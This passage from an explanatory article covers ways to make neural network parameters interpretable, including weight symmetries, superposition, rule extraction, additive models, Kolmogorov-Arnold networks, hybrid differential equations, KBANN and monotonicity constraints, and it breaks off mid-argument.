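# Making neural network parameters interpretable: building in prior knowledge and extracting rules after training

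## Why a trained network's weights are hard to read

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its builders choose the general shape of the function, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the outputs match a set of examples. The method works on tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand. Craven (1996) recounted in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that by the mid-1990s, neural networks had learned to steer a vehicle and to recognise genes in uncharacterised DNA. Much larger networks now write text and software.

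A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. They hold everything the network has learned, but they are stored as a long list of decimals, almost none of which means anything on its own. This makes it hard for a doctor to check a diagnostic system before trusting it, or for a scientist to find out whether a network has picked up a pattern in the data that people have missed.

Researchers have tried two ways to make trained networks readable. Some build prior knowledge into the network before or during training. Others train the network freely and then extract rules, formulas or programs from it. Both groups face the same difficulty, and a very small network is enough to show it.

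### Units, weights and training

The building block of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one more weight (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. Many networks use the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: σ(z) = max(0, z). The networks of the 1990s mostly used S-shaped curves instead. Units that sit between the input and the output are hidden units. A network with two inputs and three hidden units computes

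f(x₁, x₂) = a₁·σ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂) + a₃·σ(w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂ + b₃) + β

This formula has thirteen weights: six on the inputs, three biases b, three outgoing weights a, and the output bias β. One choice of values turns it into

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂)

which returns the larger of the two inputs. For 5 and 3 the units produce 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5.

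Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and scores the difference with a cost function, such as half the squared error. It then calculates how the cost would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. Suppose every weight in the network above already has the right value except a₁, which is 0.5 instead of 1. For the inputs 5 and 3, the output is 0.5·2 + 3 = 4, but it should be 5. The cost changes with a₁ at a rate equal to the error times the unit's value, (4 − 5)·2 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, a₁ rises to 0.7, which raises the output for this example to 4.4 if the other weights stay fixed. In a real run, all thirteen weights change at once, over many steps.

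The loss here depends only on the network's outputs. Without an added term that depends on the weights, all sets of weights that produce the right outputs are equally good, whether or not a person can understand them.

### A model whose parameters have meanings

An equation from biochemistry makes a useful contrast. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the substance it acts on is its substrate. The Michaelis–Menten equation gives the initial rate v of the reaction at substrate concentration S:

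v = Vmax·S/(Km + S)

Vmax is the rate when the enzyme is saturated. Setting S equal to Km gives v = Vmax/2, so Km is the substrate concentration that produces half the maximum rate. The biochemistry review *Enzymes* lists a Km of 0.3 millimoles per litre for pepsin and 15 for chymotrypsin. At 3 millimoles per litre, pepsin runs at 91% of its maximum rate and chymotrypsin at 17%.

Km also describes the underlying reaction. Enzyme and substrate join into a complex with rate constant k₁, and the complex either falls apart again (k₋₁) or releases the product (k₂). If the concentration of the complex stays steady, Km = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁. Biochemists can draw conclusions by comparing Km across enzymes. For example, phosphofructokinase, which commits sugar to being burned for energy, has a lower Km than a competing enzyme in the pathway that stores sugar. Cells therefore burn sugar when it is scarce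 and store it only when there is plenty.

The Michaelis-Menten equation is easy to read partly because it has only two parameters. *New standards for collecting and fitting steady state kinetic data* points out that this matched what the early data could determine. A ReLU network with one input and three hidden units could follow the same curve closely over the measured range, with ten weights. Anyone could still find the concentration that gives half the maximum rate by plotting the fitted curve, but no weight would equal it.

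Even Km gets its meaning from a theory, not from the fit. Michaelis and Menten assumed that binding was at equilibrium, so they took Km as a measure of how readily the complex dissociates into enzyme and substrate. Briggs and Haldane later replaced that assumption with the steady state, as *A historical overview of the need for distinction* recounts, and this gave Km a more general interpretation. The curve and any fitted value of Km stayed the same. An ordinary network has no such theory to give its weights a meaning.

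### Many sets of weights, one function

The order of the hidden units doesn't affect the output of the thirteen-weight formula. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, changes the list of numbers but not the function. K hidden units can be ordered in K! ways, which is 6 for three units, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred. In a network with several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply.

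ReLU units have a further freedom. Multiply all of a unit's incoming weights, bias included, by a positive number c, divide its outgoing weight by c, and the two changes cancel. With c = 10 the example becomes

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1·σ(10x₁ − 10x₂) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂)

and it still returns the larger input. The weight from x₂ to the first unit was −1 and is now −10. It could as well be −0.001. The size of one weight is therefore no guide to how much the corresponding input matters. Multiplying Km by ten, in contrast, changes the predicted rate at every concentration above zero.

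Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes of this kind within a broad class of well-behaved maps that must work for every setting of the weights. They also showed that each hidden unit has one redundant degree of freedom, so the thirteen weights in the example provide only ten effective degrees of freedom. More precisely, the number of functions needed to approximate everything the network can compute to within ε grows like 1/ε¹⁰ rather than 1/ε¹³.

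Some weight settings can have even more equivalents. For example, the network σ(x₂ − x₁) + σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) also returns the larger input, but no reordering or rescaling turns the first version into it.

A convention can remove most of this ambiguity by scaling every unit so that its incoming weights have length one and sorting the units in a fixed order. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a network's function then determines its weights completely. Rescaling also leaves some quantities unchanged, such as the line in the input space where a unit switches on. For example, one unit in the first version above can be read as switching on where x₁ exceeds x₂ and contributing x₁ − x₂. So reordering and rescaling rule out reading weights one number at a time, but they don't rule out reading a network unit by unit. In larger networks,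 reading unit by unit tends to fail for a different reason.

### Concepts and units do not line up

Craven and Shavlik gave several reasons why trained networks are hard to understand in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997). One was that a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. Another was that inputs interact. In an example network, raising x₂ has no effect on the output as long as x₁ is larger, but once x₂ is larger, the output rises by the same amount as x₂. A reader cannot see this from any one of the three weights attached to x₂ (−1, 1 and −1).

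Their deepest reason was that hidden units learn distributed representations. A concept that matters in the problem is often a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the second property, which researchers now call polysemanticity, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Some units in vision networks respond to both poetry and dice, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*.

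One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose it has to fit three concepts into two units. Let concept A set the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), three directions spaced evenly around a circle. A later unit can detect A by multiplying each value by the corresponding number in A's pair and adding the results. When A occurs alone, the detector for A gives 1, while those for B and C give −0.5, which a ReLU cuts to zero. The scheme works without error as long as the concepts occur one at a time. When A and B occur together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and both detectors give 0.5 where they should give 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this effect interference and attributes it to the compression. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.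 But a person reading the network can't match each unit to a single concept, because the first unit takes part in all three concepts, and B and C each need both units.

A network can also mix concepts across units when it has enough units to give each concept its own. For example, two concepts stored in two units as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) don't interfere with each other, but each unit is used for both concepts.

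Like single units, the overall pattern of hidden activity can be a poor guide to what a network computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks by measuring how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs, a standard method in neuroscience and machine learning. Two networks with more units than they needed could compute exactly the same function while their similarity patterns were nearly uncorrelated, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated patterns. This happens because a spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds to the hidden activity but not to the output. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that produce the function makes the similarity pattern unique, and each feature then counts in proportion to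 its contribution to the output. A constraint on the weights can thus determine what the task leaves open, which is the basic hope behind building in prior knowledge.

### Two families of methods

Craven and Shavlik's article separated the two families much as they are separated today. Rule extraction translates a trained network into a more comprehensible language, such as if-then rules. The alternative is to learn a simple network directly. BBP, a method of this kind that Craven developed with Jeff Jackson, adds one weighted input at a time to a network with a single layer of weights, so each weight describes a simple relation between one input and the output. On three molecular biology tasks, BBP's readable weights came with little or no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network. In recognising protein-coding DNA, both reached 93.6%, but BBP used 171 input features and the ordinary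 network used 464. BBP scored 92.7% against 90.6% in recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and 94.6% against 95.4% on the third task.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, between post-hoc analysis of a finished model and intrinsic interpretability. It counts a method as intrinsic if the readable components are part of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, passes this test. A rule set extracted from a network fails, because rewriting the rules would not change the network's output.

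### Four measures of success

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model or an extracted description gives the right answer about the world. Fidelity is the share in which the description gives the same answer as the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote both as formulas, with f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the truth:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

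A small network from Craven and Shavlik's article shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. It has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it outputs yes when the sum is above zero. Three rules describe it: yes if x₁, x₂ and x₃ hold; yes if x₁ and x₂ hold and x₅ does not; yes if x₁ and x₃ hold and x₅ does not. The rules give the same output as the network on all 32 possible inputs, so their fidelity is 100%. Suppose the inputs are medical test results and the illness is present exactly when x₅ is positive. The network and the rules are then both right on only 12 of the 32 inputs, an accuracy of 37.5%.

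Adding a fourth rule, which answers yes if x₅ holds and x₁ does not, raises accuracy to 62.5% but lowers fidelity to 75%. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that it comes from confusing two goals. Someone who uses the network only to get good rules should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, because rules that correct the network's mistakes misdescribe it.

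Fidelity measures only whether a description gives the same answers as the network. Faithfulness also requires the description to reflect the computation the network performs. The first network, which returns the larger of two numbers, could be described as "start with x₂ and add any excess of x₁ over it" or "start with x₁ and add any excess of x₂ over it". Both descriptions have perfect fidelity, but only the first matches what the units do. Gao and colleagues see a similar lack of faithfulness in many post-hoc methods, which approximate the model with an external substitute.

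Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the description. Researchers usually measure it by counting, for example, the rules and the conditions in each rule. These counts are a rough measure because comprehensibility also depends heavily on the reader. Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa note in *Making machine learning models interpretable* that medical experts accept only simple models that fit their working guidelines, and mention a brain-tumour classifier that used three of almost two hundred available variables.

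Explaining a network's answers is therefore different from making its weights readable. Rules extracted from a network with a thousand hidden units might predict all its answers without making its weights any easier to understand. Conversely, each weight in the BBP network for protein-coding DNA has a plain meaning, but few people could keep its 171 input features in mind at once. The rules are enough for a clinic that wants a dependable checklist, but an engineer who wants to remove one behaviour from a network by editing it has to know what the weights do.

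## Fixing the form of the function before training

BBP's weights had plain meanings because its designers allowed only one layer of weighted inputs. Other designs also fix the form of the equation in advance but leave more of it to training, whether a set of curves, a formula, or one missing term. The fixed parts keep the meaning their builder gave them, much as Km does in the Michaelis-Menten equation, but the model can't fit patterns that the form rules out.

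### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Training fits the constant f₀ and the K curves. For a yes-or-no question, a fixed function turns the sum into a probability. A model of house prices might have one curve for floor area and another for the building's age. The first curve shows how much an extra ten square metres adds to the price, whatever the building's age. K plots therefore describe the whole model.

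Statisticians usually build the curves from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network for each curve and trained all the networks together. Ordinary ReLU networks tended to smooth over sharp jumps, which occur in hospital data, so the team also tried a unit that computes σ(eʷ(x − b)). A weight of 4 in this unit gives a slope of about 55, so training can produce a steep step without a huge weight. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves their sum unchanged, so the team fixed each curve's height by shifting it to average zero over the training data.

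The plots describe the model exactly, so their fidelity is 100%. The additive form makes each small network's output readable, but the weights inside it are still as hard to read as those of any other network. One of the network designs has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which makes about 6,400 weights per curve.

A simple product is enough to defeat the form. In an additive model, the effect of raising x₁ can't depend on x₂, so

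F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)

For x₁·x₂ the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no choice of curves lets an additive model reproduce the product. The same test rules out the function that returns the larger of two inputs, which a ReLU network can compute with three hidden units. In some cases an additive model captures none of the product's variation. Suppose each input is either 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. The product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ, so it averages zero at each value of either input. The additive model with the smallest squared error therefore predicts zero for every combination.

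The usual remedy is to add a surface for each pair of inputs:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Setting f₁₂ to x₁·x₂ solves the problem, but the new version fails on x₁·x₂·x₃ in the same way. The pairs also make the model harder to read, because thirty inputs form 435 possible pairs and a surface is harder to understand than a curve. According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the surfaces that current methods learn are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know about the subject. Koike instead restricts each surface to one lopsided bell-shaped hill. On six tabular benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

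### Equation-learning networks

The curves of an additive model are pictures. Equation-learning networks aim for a formula, and their builders get one by giving each hidden unit a named operation in place of the usual ReLU. With one sine unit and one product unit, a two-input network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = a₁·sin(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁) + a₂·(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)·(w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂ + b₃) + β

Training adjusts the twelve weights as usual, and a penalty on their size pushes most of them towards zero. The remaining weights determine the formula. If w₂₁, w₃₂ and a₂ are 1 and the rest are zero, the network computes x₁·x₂, which additive models can't express without pairwise terms.

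Some of these weights have a meaning of their own. A weight inside the sine sets a frequency, so doubling it halves the period, and no change to the outgoing weight can cancel that. The weights in the product unit are not uniquely determined, because multiplying one bracket by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the output the same. Multiplying out the brackets gives coefficients without this ambiguity.

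A network whose form is fixed before training can represent a formula exactly only if it includes the operations the formula needs. The Michaelis-Menten equation, for example, needs division, but a network limited to sums and products can only build polynomials. It might follow the enzyme's curve closely over the measured concentrations, but any non-constant polynomial eventually grows without limit, whereas the enzyme's rate levels off at Vmax. Adding a division unit would fix this, but its output would become extremely large whenever the denominator came near zero during training. Adding operations also lets the network express more wrong formulas that happen to fit the data.

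### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, learns its operations instead of taking them from a menu. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, moved the nonlinear function from the unit to the connection. Every connection carries its own learnable curve, and the units only add. The idea comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded domain has the form

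f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. Curves of one variable and addition are thus enough to build everything, including products. To multiply x and y, let one hidden unit add x + y and another add x² + y². Half the square of the first, minus half of the second, is xy. For 3 and 4 the units hold 7 and 25, and the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12.

The curves in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can be jagged or even fractal, and training may never find them, which makes the theorem less useful in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only its pattern of adding and composing functions of one variable. Their networks (KANs) use smooth curves and can have any number of layers and units, but a given network is not guaranteed to be able to represent a given function. A KAN without a hidden layer is an additive model.

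Each curve is a fixed smooth function plus a spline:

φ(x) = w_b·b(x) + w_s·Σ cᵢBᵢ(x)

The Bᵢ are overlapping bumps, each covering a short stretch of the input range, and training sets their heights cᵢ. Each weight cᵢ therefore raises or lowers the curve only near one place. A finer grid of bumps makes the curve more precise but needs more weights. With G grid intervals, a KAN has roughly G times as many weights as an ordinary network with the same layout.

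To show how a person could get a formula out of a KAN, Liu and colleagues generated data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) and trained a network that started with five hidden units and fifteen curves. A penalty during training shrank the curves, most of them to almost nothing. The software then deleted every hidden unit whose largest incoming or outgoing curve was negligible. One unit remained, with three curves that looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user names each shape or picks it from a list the software suggests, and the software fits its stretch and shift. After further training, the resulting formula was 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0sin(3.14x)), which is correct to the precision shown.

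The example is favourable because the data came from a formula that a tiny KAN can represent. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that a KAN can also predict well with curves that match no simple formula. Its method includes named functions during training, which makes KANs similar to equation-learning networks. Larger KANs are also harder to interpret. A KAN with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 210 curves, and 110 of them take as input a mixture that has no name.

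### How KANs compare with ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs fitted fifteen special functions from mathematics and physics more accurately than ordinary networks with the same number of weights. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, tried a much wider range of tasks, and gave both kinds of network equal numbers of weights or equal amounts of computation. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical review, summarised their results as follows:

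| Task | Ordinary network | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (accuracy) | 86.16% | 85.96% |
| Computer vision (accuracy) | 85.88% | 77.88% |
| Language (accuracy) | 80.45% | 79.95% |
| Audio (accuracy) | 17.74% | 15.49% |
| Symbolic formulas (error, lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0012 |

KANs beat ordinary networks only on formulas, and that advantage seems to come from the splines. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline activations, these matched or beat KANs on formulas too. Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the splines, which assume smoothness. Mathematical formulas are usually smooth, whereas photographs are full of sharp edges. They also cite training times for KANs that are 1.36 to 100 times as long as for ordinary networks. Their review concludes that KANs are a specialised tool, but its accuracy figures come from Yu and colleagues, so the two papers count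 as one set of experiments.

Later comparisons are more mixed. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on nine of twelve classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently better, although the best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster than the best ordinary network.

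*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. On this physics problem, where lower energy is better, a KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an ordinary network with default settings. When the ordinary network had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the gap was below 0.0001, and which network did better depended on whether training was limited by passes or by seconds. A published gap of this size may be due more to tuning than to the difference between the two designs.

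These comparisons all measure how well the networks predict. Someone who wants a formula from a small scientific dataset can ignore the result on photographs and look at the formula task, where KANs did best. But a good score on that task doesn't guarantee that a person can identify the function each curve represents.

### Known equations with one learned term

Scientists often know part of an equation already. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, keep the known part as it is and let a network stand in for the rest. (Another approach trains an ordinary network and adds a penalty to the cost when it violates a physical law.) Their opening example is a classic model of prey x and predators y, known as the Lotka-Volterra equations:

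dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = γxy − δy

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die off at rate δ. The two xy terms describe what happens when the species meet: prey get eaten and predators breed. Suppose a scientist knows about the births and deaths but not about the meetings. The hybrid model is then

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −δy + U₂(x, y)

where a small network with two hidden layers of five units supplies both U₁ and U₂. During training, a numerical solver runs the equations forward from the starting populations. The cost is the gap between the resulting curves and the data. The network never sees a correct value of U₁ or U₂. It has to find functions that make the populations come out right.

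The trained network is still a black box, but a small one with a known job. The next step is symbolic regression, a search over short formulas. The computer evaluates the network at many points (x, y) and lists candidate terms such as x, y, x², xy, y² and sin x. It then looks for coefficients ξ that reproduce the network's output U from the table of candidates Θ while keeping as many coefficients as possible at zero:

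minimise ‖U − Θξ‖ + λ·Σ|ξᵢ|

A larger λ gives a shorter formula and a looser fit.

Rackauckas and colleagues simulated their data with α = 1.3, β = 0.9, γ = 0.8 and δ = 1.8, and tried two setups. One had 31 measurements of both species with 5% noise, and the modeller knew α and δ. The other had 61 measurements of the prey but only six of the predators, with 1% noise, and the death rate δ was also unknown. Symbolic regression on the network kept only the interaction terms, with β ≈ 0.924 and γ ≈ 0.815, within 3% of the true values. The same kind of search failed directly on the data, without the known terms or the network. With straight lines drawn between the six predator measurements, for instance, it returned dy/dt = 2.19x² − 0.64x³ + 0.05x⁴ − 0.01y⁴.

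The team then refitted the coefficients and ran the recovered equations past the end of the data. In their plot of the result, the populations keep rising and falling. Rackauckas writes in *Scientific Machine Learning*, a post on the blog Stochastic Lifestyle, that the prediction also gets the length of the cycle right. This is impressive for the setup with 31 measurements because they cover less than one full cycle.

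The known terms deserve much of the credit, as a change of units makes clear. Write X = γx and Y = βy, and the equations become

dX/dt = αX − XY

dY/dt = XY − δY

The coefficients β and γ have disappeared, so they only set the scale on which each population is measured. A 3% error in β changes the predicted predator numbers by about 3% and barely affects the timing, which depends mainly on α and δ. In the setup with 31 measurements, the modeller supplied α and δ, and the network had to learn that the missing term is proportional to xy. Once the equations have that form, any positive coefficients produce endless cycles.

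The discovery also often fails. Rackauckas and colleagues repeated the version with both species measured 500 times, at noise levels from 0.1% to 5%, without tuning. Of the 498 runs that finished, about half recovered the right equations. Most of the failures they plotted still looked like good fits, so a close match to the data doesn't prove that the formula is right. When a reader of the blog post changed the starting number of predators from 0.1 to 10, the method no longer found the correct formula, although the network had trained without trouble. In reply, Rackauckas called symbolic regression the "most finicky" step and recommended other versions of the algorithm.

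The team also applied the method to records of hares and lynx from Hudson Bay between 1900 and 1920, and again recovered interaction terms in xy. This shows that the method can find the textbook model in real data, but it doesn't show that the model is correct, because nobody knows the true equations for these populations.

In another example, the hybrid form gives meaning to individual weights. The model learns from simulated data how a population grows and spreads along a line. A small network represents the growth, and three weights represent the spread by multiplying the densities at a point's left neighbour, the point itself and its right neighbour. In ordinary diffusion, a point gains from both neighbours and loses twice its own density, so the weights should be in the proportions 1, −2, 1. The trained weights had these proportions. A penalty had pushed them to add up to zero, so the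 data were needed only to show that the left and right weights should be equal.

A hybrid model can't represent influences that are missing from its inputs, such as the seasons or a third species. The learned part can also include effects that belong in the known part. When δ is unknown, for example, U₂ can account for some of the predators' deaths, because it has y as an input, and the predictions stay the same. A wrong known term causes a similar problem, because the network then learns the interaction mixed with a correction for the error.

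### Does a readable form cost accuracy?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Most of the evidence concerns additive models on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a measured quantity. Agarwal and colleagues compared their neural additive models with several alternatives on four such datasets. Results for the two on the left below are AUC scores, which measure how well a model ranks cases and have a maximum of 1. Results for the two on the right show the size of the typical error, so lower is better.

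| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Additive model built from trees | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

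Boosted trees add up many small decision trees and can combine inputs freely. On the intensive care and fraud tasks, the additive models did about as well as the unrestricted network. On house prices, the neural additive model's error was 14% higher than the network's. Location probably accounts for part of this gap. The model's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, and an additive model has to apply each jump to every town at that longitude, however far north or south the town is.

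*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) provides much broader evidence than the four datasets from 2020. It reviews 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. The original authors judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two equal on 9%. For most of the rest, they gave no clear judgement. The reviewers therefore analysed the reported scores and found that neither kind of model was consistently better on any of the three most common measures. In older studies, additive models did better on small datasets and networks did slightly better on large ones, but both differences had faded by about 2017.

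The datasets are mostly small, with a median of 1,400 rows and seven input columns. About 46% came from environmental and agricultural science, 33% from engineering, mathematics and computer science, and only 6% from health. The networks were also small. Among papers that reported the number of hidden layers, 70% used just one. Among those that gave enough detail to count the weights, the median was 21, excluding weights attached to the inputs. Performing as well as a network of that size is weak evidence about how a method would compare with a large, well-tuned one.

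Results also varied greatly between research teams. After adjusting for the field, the year and the size of the data, Doohan and colleagues found that between 76% and 97% of the remaining variation lay between papers rather than between datasets within a paper. Some of this must reflect differences in the data each team studied. Some could also come from differences in how carefully teams tuned their networks, but the papers seldom gave enough detail to tell.

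*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that on tabular data, additive models remain competitive with neural networks, especially when the dataset is small, but boosted trees generally beat deep networks. Doohan and colleagues did not compare additive models with boosted trees. Agarwal and colleagues found that boosted trees beat the neural additive model on all four datasets, though by only 0.001 on the fraud dataset.

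The performance lost by using an interpretable model also depends on which model is chosen. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, for seven tabular datasets. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and boosted trees 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and boosted trees 0.942, while a decision tree, which the paper also counts as interpretable, scored 0.844.

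Rudin's claim therefore holds for many tables of modest size, where an additive model often loses little or no accuracy. It is not a general rule, because it fails when the answer depends on combinations of inputs that the chosen form leaves out. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, but it is easy to check by training boosted trees on the same data and measuring how much more accurate they are.

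Tables also have an advantage over other data because their columns already mean something. An additive model of photographs would have one curve for the brightness of each pixel, and nobody could learn anything from the curve for pixel 5,012. To get a readable equation from such data, one must first turn the pixels into named quantities, for instance with a network trained to predict concepts that people have chosen.

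## Restricting where training can search

People often know something useful about a problem that they can't write as an equation. A biologist may have a few rules of thumb from the literature, and a bank may know only that a higher income should never count against an applicant. Methods for using such knowledge usually keep an ordinary network and influence which weights training finds by setting the starting weights, ruling out some values, or adding a penalty to the loss.

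### Starting from rules

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) turned a set of if-then rules into a network and then trained it on examples. In their method, KBANN, the facts in the rules become inputs, the intermediate conclusions hidden units, and the final conclusion the output. Each unit passes its sum z through the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is near 0 for very negative sums and near 1 for large positive ones.

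A rule whose conditions must all hold becomes an AND unit. It has a weight of ω on each condition that must be true, −ω on each condition that must be false, and a bias of −(P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. An OR unit has a weight of ω on each alternative and a bias of −½ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4.

Their main test was recognising promoters in DNA. One rule from the biological literature concerns a region about ten positions before the point where the copying of the gene begins. It holds if the letters TATAAT appear from position −14 onwards. Each position has four inputs, one per letter, so the rule becomes

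σ(4·T₋₁₄ + 4·A₋₁₃ + 4·T₋₁₂ + 4·A₋₁₁ + 4·A₋₁₀ + 4·T₋₉ − 22)

If all six letters match, the sum is 24 − 22 = 2 and the unit's value is 0.88. If one letter is wrong, the sum is −2 and the value is 0.12.

Three more rules describe other forms of the same region. Each has its own AND unit, and an OR unit called "minus-10" combines the four. A single unit for all the conditions would not work, because half of one pattern and half of another could switch it on. Higher in the network, a unit called "contact" requires both minus-10 and a similar region called minus-35. The output requires contact and another set of patterns called "conformation".

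At this stage the network only reproduces the rules. To let training revise them, KBANN adds any inputs that the rules leave out, then adds links with zero weight so that every unit connects to all units one level up. It then shifts all weights by small random amounts. A DNA sequence in this task has 57 positions, encoded as 228 inputs, so the TATAAT unit ends up with six strong links and 222 weak ones. The user can also add hidden units for concepts that the rules lack.

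Starting from rules creates a problem for training, because the network's outputs are close to 0 or 1 from the outset, even when they are wrong. With squared error, the correction to a sigmoid output unit shrinks as its output approaches either value. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, which avoids this. When the output is 0.01 and should be 1, the correction is about a hundred times as large with cross-entropy as with squared error.

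The original promoter rules required exact matches, so they classified all 106 examples in the dataset as non-promoters, although half were promoters. KBANN made four errors when each example was tested in turn on a network trained on the other 105. The dataset's page, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), lists eight errors for an ordinary network, 12 for a method that a biologist devised by hand, and 19 for a decision tree.

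A difference of four errors is small, but the rules helped much more when examples were scarce. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 examples to get within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

Towell and Shavlik also found that KBANN's advantage depended on both its layout and its starting weights. A network with KBANN's layout but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary one. An ordinary network improved when it was connected mainly to the inputs that the rules mention, but it still did worse than KBANN.

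Starting from rules can reduce accuracy when data are plentiful. On a second task, finding the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out when making proteins, KBANN again did much better than the ordinary network with few examples, but its error rate was about two percentage points higher with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest, as one explanation, that the rules kept training away from better solutions. Wrong rules can also reduce accuracy. In the promoter task, KBANN lost its advantage once about 30% of the conditions had been reversed, although adding one irrelevant condition for every two original ones had little effect.

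### Forbidding negative weights

The bank knows that the score should not fall when income rises, but this gives no rule for accepting or rejecting anyone. A network's score will never fall as income rises if all its weights except the biases are zero or positive and its units use an increasing function, such as a ReLU or an S-shaped curve.

The proof goes layer by layer. If one input rises and the others stay the same, the weighted sum in each first-layer unit rises or stays the same, because the weights are non-negative. The unit's value does too, because σ is increasing. The next layer then receives values that have not fallen, and the same argument applies to every layer up to the output. The guarantee therefore holds for every possible applicant.

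During training, the computer can reset any negative weight to zero after each step, or it can adjust an unrestricted number z and use eᶻ, which is always positive, as the weight. If only income needs the guarantee, the first-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign, but all weights in later layers must still be non-negative.

This restriction excludes many functions that do rise with their inputs. For example, the network in the first section that returns the larger of two numbers has three negative weights, although its output never falls when an input rises. No ReLU network with non-negative weights can replace it. The slope of a ReLU is 0 when its sum is negative and 1 when its sum is positive. Raising x₂ can't lower any unit's sum, so it can switch slopes only from 0 to 1. The effect of x₁ on the output is a sum of products of these slopes and the weights, so it can't shrink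 when x₂ rises:

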